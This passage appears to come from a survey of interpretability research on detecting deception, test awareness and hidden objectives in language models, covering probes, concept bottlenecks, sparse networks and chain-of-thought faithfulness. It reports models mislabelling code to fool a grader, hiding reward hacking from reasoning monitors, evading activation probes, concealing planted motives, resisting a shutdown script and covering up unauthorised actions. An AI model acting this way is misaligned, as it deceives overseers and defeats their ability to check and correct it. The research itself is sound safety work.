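Later researchers returned to labels, but used them to mark deception instead of truth. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) developed an influential probe of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes how to reproduce it:

1. Collect true statements and put each one after two instructions, one honest and one deceptive.
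2. Run both versions through Llama 3.3 70B and record the residual stream after layer 22.
3. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Run the probe on 1,000 ordinary responses and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms.
5. Apply it to every token of the model's responses in other situations, such as role-play.

In a similar experiment, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses the instruction "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world" and an honest counterpart. The model's response begins "The blue whale is the" in both cases, so any difference between the activations must come from the instruction. This controls well for the content of the statement. But if the statements are all true, the deceptive examples contain no lies, and the probe may learn only to detect that the model has been told to play a deceptive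 person.

How useful such a probe is depends on how well it detects other kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets of responses not used in training. It argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception instead of one general detector, though it also concludes that its probes respond more to intent than to particular content. One comparison reports the best probe for each dataset after trying them all. This shows what a perfectly chosen probe could do, but a monitor has to choose a probe before knowing which responses are deceptive.

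When a probe fails on new data, the information it needs may be missing, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. To tell these apart, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains a probe on role-play responses from Llama-3.1-8B and tests it on three other datasets. It also finds the 100 directions in which the role-play activations vary most and, for each of the other datasets, trains a new probe that uses only those directions. If the new probe succeeds where the original failed, those directions contained the useful information, but the original probe combined them badly.

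*Rift* (2026) tests whether a probe can carry over to a different model. Activations from different models have different lengths and coordinates, so it replaces each activation $h(x)$ with its cosine similarity to the same model's activations for 48 shared reference inputs, $a_1$ to $a_{48}$:

$$c(x) = \big(\cos(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ \cos(h(x), h(a_{48}))\big).$$

These similarities don't change if we rotate a model's activations. A probe trained on Qwen's similarities also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and *Rift* reports that the signal carried over between languages. So the probe is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network. But the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and all of them lied because the prompt told them to. The shared signal might therefore come from following an instruction to lie, which a model that deceives for its own purposes wouldn't be doing.

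### What counts as a deceptive example?

Chughtai, who had worked on the original deception probe, later joined Smith and Nanda in arguing that researchers lack the examples needed to evaluate such detectors. They identified three problems with the existing examples.

The deception may not be strategic. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by seeing whether it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent might believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice seems closer to the dog, as does the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. The near-perfect score of the probe that detected the second model's trigger may therefore be weak evidence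 about whether probes can detect strategic deception.

Another problem is that a model that lies may be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often answered that it would be an AI safety researcher. It rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have led Gemini to treat the scenario as a test, but Gemini described its posture and voice without being asked any such question. A popular test in which the model conceals insider trading is ambiguous in the same way, because the model is playing a trading bot called Alpha.

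Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini's claim to be Qwen looks like a lie, because it says otherwise in other conversations, but they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed its belief about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

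We often work out what people believe from what they want and what they do. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety. But we are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and almost all of its behavior in a conversation is text.

Researchers could label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. This works for many current cases, but it would mislabel all unstated deception as honest, so a detector could score well by recognising only deception that the model puts into words. Researchers could also train a model to hold a known false belief, but they would have to check that it really holds the belief. A probe trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but point out that nobody can show it without examples of strategic lies to test on.

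Even perfectly labelled examples of deception might not be enough to train a reliable probe, because deception may not correspond to any single internal feature. A chess program can often play a certain type of attack without having an internal feature for it, because it finds each attack by searching through possible moves. A probe would then have nothing consistent to detect. Smith and colleagues don't expect language models to work exactly like this, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour needn't have a common internal cause.

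They are more hopeful about models that act, since an action can contradict what the model says. In one such case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations from their natural language autoencoder (NLA) mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, not at the tokens before it. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis of how features influenced the output also supported a fairly innocent explanation. It showed that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied more on its own result.

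In another case, which looks worse, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code but used one anyway. It also added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The NLA's explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task. Anyone can see the false label in the code, but the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

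Test awareness is somewhat easier to study than deception because researchers know which conversations are tests, though not what the model believes about them. It also matters in practice, because good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model recognised the test.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. This is good evidence that the original result was misleading, but Google DeepMind cautions that it is hard to verify that such a change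 comes from reduced test awareness rather than a side effect of altering the activations.

Anthropic has since looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. One test gives the model a chance to blackmail the person about to shut it down. In one run, Opus declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

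NLAs often invent details, so this sentence alone proves little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed when a model's suspicion should change. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and had a language model judge whether the NLA's explanation of each token referred to a test. If any explanation did, they counted the transcript as test-aware. Two of the researchers also judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97%.

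They made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** Only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using Claude for coding counted as test-aware, and both were about designing tests. Readings rose above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test in writing.
- **Steering.** On all six evaluations they tried, steering the model towards test awareness raised the readings and steering it away lowered them.
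- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just analysed a sample in the lab. Readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results support the claim that the readings contain some information about test awareness, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. With 50 explanations per transcript, even a small error rate adds up. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, about 4.9% of transcripts would count as test-aware. With 100 explanations, that figure would nearly double. The researchers therefore recommend using the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate the model's confidence.

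The method also missed some awareness that the model openly expressed. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned testing in writing more often than the NLA readings detected that awareness, partly because a random sample of 50 tokens often misses a short passage in a long response. But even at tokens next to the written mention, the explanations didn't refer to a test. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test.

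It is also unclear whether the readings show a belief. An activation may represent that a question looks like one from a benchmark without the model treating the conversation as a test. The judge was supposed to ignore descriptions of the format, but counted some explanations as test-aware because they named the benchmark whose format the task matched. Making prompts more realistic changes both their format and the plausibility of the situation, so it can't fully separate recognizing a benchmark's format from believing that the conversation is a test. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but mainly shows that the NLA can detect a test-related direction that researchers have added. To show that the model uses such a belief, researchers would also need to show that changing it changes the model's decisions, as Anthropic tried to do with Sonnet 4.5.

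Researchers could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might work, but the model could then reconsider the whole transcript and notice clues it had missed while responding, or it could answer dishonestly. They suspect that NLAs have less trouble with these problems, because an NLA receives only one activation and is trained to describe it fully. This seems reasonable, though NLA training also allows false descriptions.

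### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Researchers can get closer to ground truth by giving a model a hidden motive and then asking auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. The biases included higher scores for recipes with chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

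Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in this way. They varied which tools the auditor could use, including conversation with the model, an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to do more than notice odd behaviours such as the chocolate; it had to discover that the model knew these behaviours exploited documented flaws in reward models.

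Auditors with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful audit, Sonnet asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and found NLA explanations that described it as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help the auditors. It had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

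This is stronger evidence than the test-awareness readings because the researchers knew the right answer. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already reflected the invented documents, even though its later training data didn't contain them. Some of what it wrote may therefore have come from its weights rather than from the activation. This may not matter much to an auditor, since the copied weights came from the suspect model, but it makes the experiment less useful for finding out what the activation contained.

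The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The NLA helped auditors explain the odd behaviours more than it helped them find new ones. When the auditors could search only the first-stage training data, they often found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

The grading could also have affected the results. The researchers had changed the rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internal states, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. This seems fair given what they wanted to measure, and they settled the rules before grading all the audits. A motive that arises in ordinary training might be harder to find. This one came with documents that named and explained it, so the model had a ready-made description for the NLA to repeat.

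### Two laboratories change course

Experiences like these have changed what interpretability researchers try to do. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

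Google DeepMind gives two kinds of reasons. The first is that models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth investigating, such as test awareness and signs of scheming. The second is that progress towards complete explanations had been disappointing, in the team's own work and elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders' reconstruction errors and networks' tendency to compensate for ablated parts remained obstacles. The most important behaviours now involved large models that used tools and reasoned at length, which made them much harder to analyse with existing methods.

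Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was mainly trying to improve how well the autoencoders rebuilt activations. The team learned more by testing them on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but worse than probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports the same conclusion, since the direction that reduced the model's test awareness came from a single pair of prompts.

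Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behavior is to read its written reasoning and change its prompt, without examining its internal states. Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like resistance to human control. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini always complied.

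Some researchers thought the new strategy gave up too much. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful. The team agrees that part of the field should continue with basic science and says it can't rule out that the more ambitious approach will succeed. It argues only that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical tasks.

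Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly worked on a long-term programme to break networks into understandable components and explain how they interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main practical aims are to detect misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

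Lindsey emphasises new needs more than disappointment with the old programme. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs may not show. Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers therefore have more need for readings of internal states, but they are losing some of the written evidence they have used to check those readings.

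## Does training a network to be readable remove these limits?

Many of the difficulties described so far arise because the networks were not trained to be readable. Researchers could instead build readable parts into a network, or train it to report on itself, so that they would not have to guess afterwards what its internal states mean.

### The case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for building models to be readable in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She was writing about decisions such as parole and medical treatment, where a wrong explanation can hurt someone.

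Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a black box can't match it on every input, because an explanation that did could replace the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and users can't easily tell which cases those are. Even when the two agree, they may do so for different reasons. Journalists had approximated COMPAS, a secret American tool for predicting reoffending, with a model that used race. Rudin objected that this doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data.

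Rudin preferred models that people can read directly. One of her example models predicts that someone will be arrested again if they have more than three prior offences, if they are a man aged 18 to 20, or if they are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. She thinks such cases are common, because when many different models fit the data equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

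This argument works best for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age. As Gao and colleagues explain, a generalized additive model gives each column $x_i$ its own curve and adds up the results:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Anyone can plot the curves and see what each column does. But raw text has no such columns, and these models were too limited for complex language tasks. Building a readable language model therefore requires creating meaningful columns first.

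### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, had a network create the columns itself. It turns the input $x$ into a list of named concepts $c$, and predicts the answer $y$ from those concepts alone:

$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y.$$

For example, $x$ could be an X-ray of a knee, $c$ could include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and $y$ could be the severity of arthritis. Training needs the right concepts as well as the right answer for each example, and minimises two losses together:

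$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_y\big(\psi(\phi(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j \mathcal{L}_c\big(\phi_j(x),\, c_j\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong answers and the second wrong concepts, while $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that entry and get a new prediction. In Koh and colleagues' tests, these networks graded knee X-rays as accurately as an ordinary network, but were somewhat worse at identifying bird species.

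A concept's value can carry information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose two equally common species of bird both have a red crown, and no other concept on the list distinguishes them. If the network gives "red crown" a probability of 0.99 for both species, the concept loss is 0.01, but the second step can only guess the species, which adds a loss of 0.69. If the network instead gives 0.99 for one species and 0.95 for the other, the average concept loss rises only to 0.03, and the second step can learn to tell the species apart by the difference. The species loss can then fall almost to zero, so the total drops from 0.70 to about 0.03 when $\lambda = 1$. The network still correctly predicts a red crown for every bird, but the probability now also encodes the species.

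Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1, or training the second step only on the correct concepts, would prevent this leak, but then the network couldn't tell the two species apart. Gao and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, because a strict bottleneck discards any useful information that its concepts don't cover. Hybrid designs add a side channel for that information, which restores accuracy but lets part of the prediction bypass the named concepts.

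### Steerling-8B

In 2026, Guide Labs extended this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company sells readable models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are practical. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, needed concept labels for a large part of its training text. They had another language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them topics. A smaller model then labeled 1.5 trillion tokens with these concepts.

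Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked tokens, working through a text in blocks. Just before it scores the possible tokens, a *concept module* splits the activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

Each $K_i$ is a learned direction for one of the named concepts, and $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model considers that concept present. The $U_j$ are directions for a much larger set of unlabelled concepts that the model works out for itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score of a token $y$ is a weighted sum of the activation with weights $W_y$, so it splits in the same way:

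$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Suppose "Austin" has a score of 10, with 4 from a concept for Texas, 3 from one for state capitals, 2 from unlabelled concepts and 1 from the remainder. Removing the Texas concept and keeping everything else fixed lowers the score to exactly 6.

The formula is exact only because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out. It would be just as exact if the named directions were random or, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, if nearly all of the prediction came from $\varepsilon$. They therefore used extra losses to make the decomposition informative.

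The concept loss compares $k_i$ with the labels. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the loss uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once among the passage's masked tokens. If two masked tokens have values of 0.5 and 0.6 for a concept, that probability is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. Another loss trains the unlabelled concepts to account for what the labelled ones leave out, and a third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also drops the remainder at random so that the model can't depend on it.

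To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's own concept values with the correct ones, especially early in training. They did this less over time so that the model would learn to use its own values, but that presumably allows more leakage. The loss that separates named from unlabelled concepts also detects only linear dependence, so it can completely miss a nonlinear relationship such as parity.

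### How much do the named concepts explain?

On average, 87.6% of the size of a token's score came from the concept module rather than the remainder. This figure combines named and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person can read. It would still be 87.6% if named concepts supplied 10% of the score and unlabelled ones 77.6%.

The concepts' names also need checking. Madsen and colleagues took 100 concepts and showed people the words most strongly associated with each in the training text. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each name. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

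This is good evidence that the names suit the text, though from a small sample. It is weaker evidence about the directions the model learned. A language model compared each concept's name with the tokens its direction promotes most, and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. The training labels were also rough. On new passages, the labelling model's choices averaged 2.94 on a five-point scale of relevance, where 2 means the concept is minimally present.

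Guide Labs' most important claim is that the overhead of readability need not grow with model size. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and masked-token models, with and without the concept module, over a 1,000-fold range of computing power. They conclude that the module adds a small, fixed overhead. The module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest readable models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes later improvement look faster and the trends harder to interpret. A formula fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

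All four measures of readability improved with scale. That is encouraging, but training directly rewarded or encouraged three of them, so to some extent the larger models just got better at their training targets. The fourth, which training did not directly reward or encourage, was how well the promoted tokens matched a concept's name.

On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This suggests the model is usable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability on performance, because the models also differ in their data and designs. The paired experiments are better evidence of that effect.

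Most of Steerling-8B would still be opaque even if every concept had a perfect name. The concept module shows how the last activation becomes a prediction, but the transformer that computes that activation is as hard to read as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. They also steer the model by adding concept directions at earlier layers, and the exact formula doesn't predict how the later layers will process the change.

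### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make the computation itself readable. They trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections for a researcher to follow. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

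Limiting the number of nonzero weights also restores some meaning to the individual numbers in the residual stream. An ordinary network works equally well if we rotate its residual stream and adjust the weights to match. But if a neuron reads only the first of two numbers, with weights (3, 0), the 53-degree rotation used earlier changes its weights to (1.8, 2.4), so it needs two connections instead of one. Training that limits the number of connections therefore favours the original coordinates.

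In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end. This small circuit could do the task with the rest of the network ablated, and removing it badly damaged performance. The removal test matters because, in the network with four neurons and two circuits, removing one complete circuit changed no answers.

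Across such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They suggest using sparse models to study simple mechanisms, and have made preliminary attempts to connect them to existing ordinary models.

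### Can a model report on its own states?

Developers could ask a network what it is doing instead of making its parts readable. But a language model is trained on a lot of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so it can produce a plausible report that doesn't depend on its internal states. To test whether a report does depend on them, researchers need to know what those states contain.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey recorded the direction in Claude's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that direction to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one.

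In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also added the "bread" direction to Claude's earlier activations, Claude more often said it had meant to write the word, so its answer depended partly on its internal states. But it sometimes invented a reason for having written the word.

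Later tests suggest that this ability is not limited to the best models, but also that it is not very robust. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, reproduced the 20% figure with Llama-3.1-8B, but performance collapsed when they changed the question, for example to multiple choice. The model was much better at judging how strong an injection was, with up to 70% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing.

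Lindsey had also told Claude to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. Claude represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Other researchers have since found the same effect in 14 open models, the smallest with only 270 million parameters. They saw no clear trend with model size and suspect a simple mechanism, in which the instruction marks certain tokens as worth attending to.

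Self-reports that are right one time in five can't replace a probe. Models trained to describe their own features do better, but researchers can train them only on facts already established by other means.

### Why written reasoning can mislead

The explanation people see most often is a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. It can be unfaithful because the answer doesn't have to depend on it. The model can also attend to the original question when it writes the answer. If someone adds to the prompt that a professor favours option B, that remark can influence the answer directly, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. Ordinary training scores the final answer, not whether the reasoning describes how the model reached it.

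Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions and selected cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so to solve a hard enough problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Researchers can test this by changing one of those results, which should change the answer. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be informative about a long calculation than about a small bias that the model can act on without writing anything.

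In October 2026, Google described a case in which training accidentally put pressure on this text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to earn a high score without properly doing the task, was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any released model.

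| During the run | Change |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If we treat the signs of shortcuts as a rough count, the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement, even though its behaviour got somewhat worse.

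In a similar run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that penalising the reasoning text caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. It doesn't show that this also caused the extra shortcuts, which may have come from training in general. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

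Researchers had already produced the effect deliberately in a coding agent by basing part of its reward on a monitor's verdict on its reasoning. A little of this training improved the agent's behaviour, but with more of it the agent kept cheating and hid its intentions. The danger may also depend on how well a model can control its written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any newer model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

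### Accuracy or approval?

Ordinary activations have an advantage over all these trained explanations. The standard loss doesn't measure what a probe would find in them, so training doesn't directly reward activations that look harmless. This may be the best argument for continuing to read networks that weren't trained to be readable.

The advantage lasts only while developers don't use the activations to train or select models. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests without being detected by a probe. They could often reduce the share of harmful cases the probe caught from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the attacks still worked. So a model can behave harmfully without producing activations that a given probe recognises. Models don't seem able to do this just because they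 are told to. When researchers told two Qwen3 models to give wrong answers deliberately and hide the deception from a probe, the probe worked as well as before. But training a model against a probe's reading, or repeatedly choosing whichever version looks most honest, could produce activations that the probe misreads.

Training a model to explain itself can reward pleasing but false explanations, depending on how researchers score them. If the score reflects how reasonable a description of a feature sounds to a person or another model, a false description can score well. It scores poorly if researchers instead check it against the measured effect of removing that feature.

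Steerling-8B's labels are somewhere between these cases, since another model chose them by reading the text. That is probably good enough for a topic such as chess, but not for deception, because a passage containing a successful lie looks like an honest one and the labelling model would have no basis for marking it. Training on such labels would produce a concept that detects text that *looks* deceptive. This is the same difficulty as with the guarded diamond.

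### What building it in changes

The named concepts in a concept module contribute directly to the output by known amounts, which settles whether the network uses them. Answering that question for probes took many experiments. Because the list of concepts is fixed in advance, two training runs also produce comparable parts, whereas sparse autoencoders trained from different starting values often learn different features. However, a different list would give another equally exact decomposition, so the problem of identifiability partly becomes a choice made by the designers.

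Removing a word to measure how much it matters can create an input unlike anything in a model's training. Training on masked text partly solves this problem for Steerling-8B, because researchers can replace the word with the mask, which the model has seen constantly. However, Madsen and colleagues' method moves gradually from the mask's list of numbers to the word's and adds up the effects along the way. They describe the whole path as familiar to the model, but training included only its two ends, not the mixtures between them.

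Training for readability replaces other difficulties with new ones. Researchers no longer have to name each concept direction after training, but they have to trust the labels used during training and check for leakage. A sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild part of an activation, and Steerling-8B similarly leaves part of it in unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Weight-sparse networks make individual connections easier to follow, but they need so much computing power that nobody has yet built a highly capable one.

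Some limits don't depend on the network's design. A readable network can still be wrong about the world, and its activations on one input don't show what it would do on another. Even if a network has a concept labelled "deception", researchers still lack the reliable examples of strategic lying they would need to test it. The behaviour that most worries auditors, such as recognising tests and covering up unauthorised actions, has appeared mainly in models that are far more capable than Steerling-8B and were not built around named concepts.
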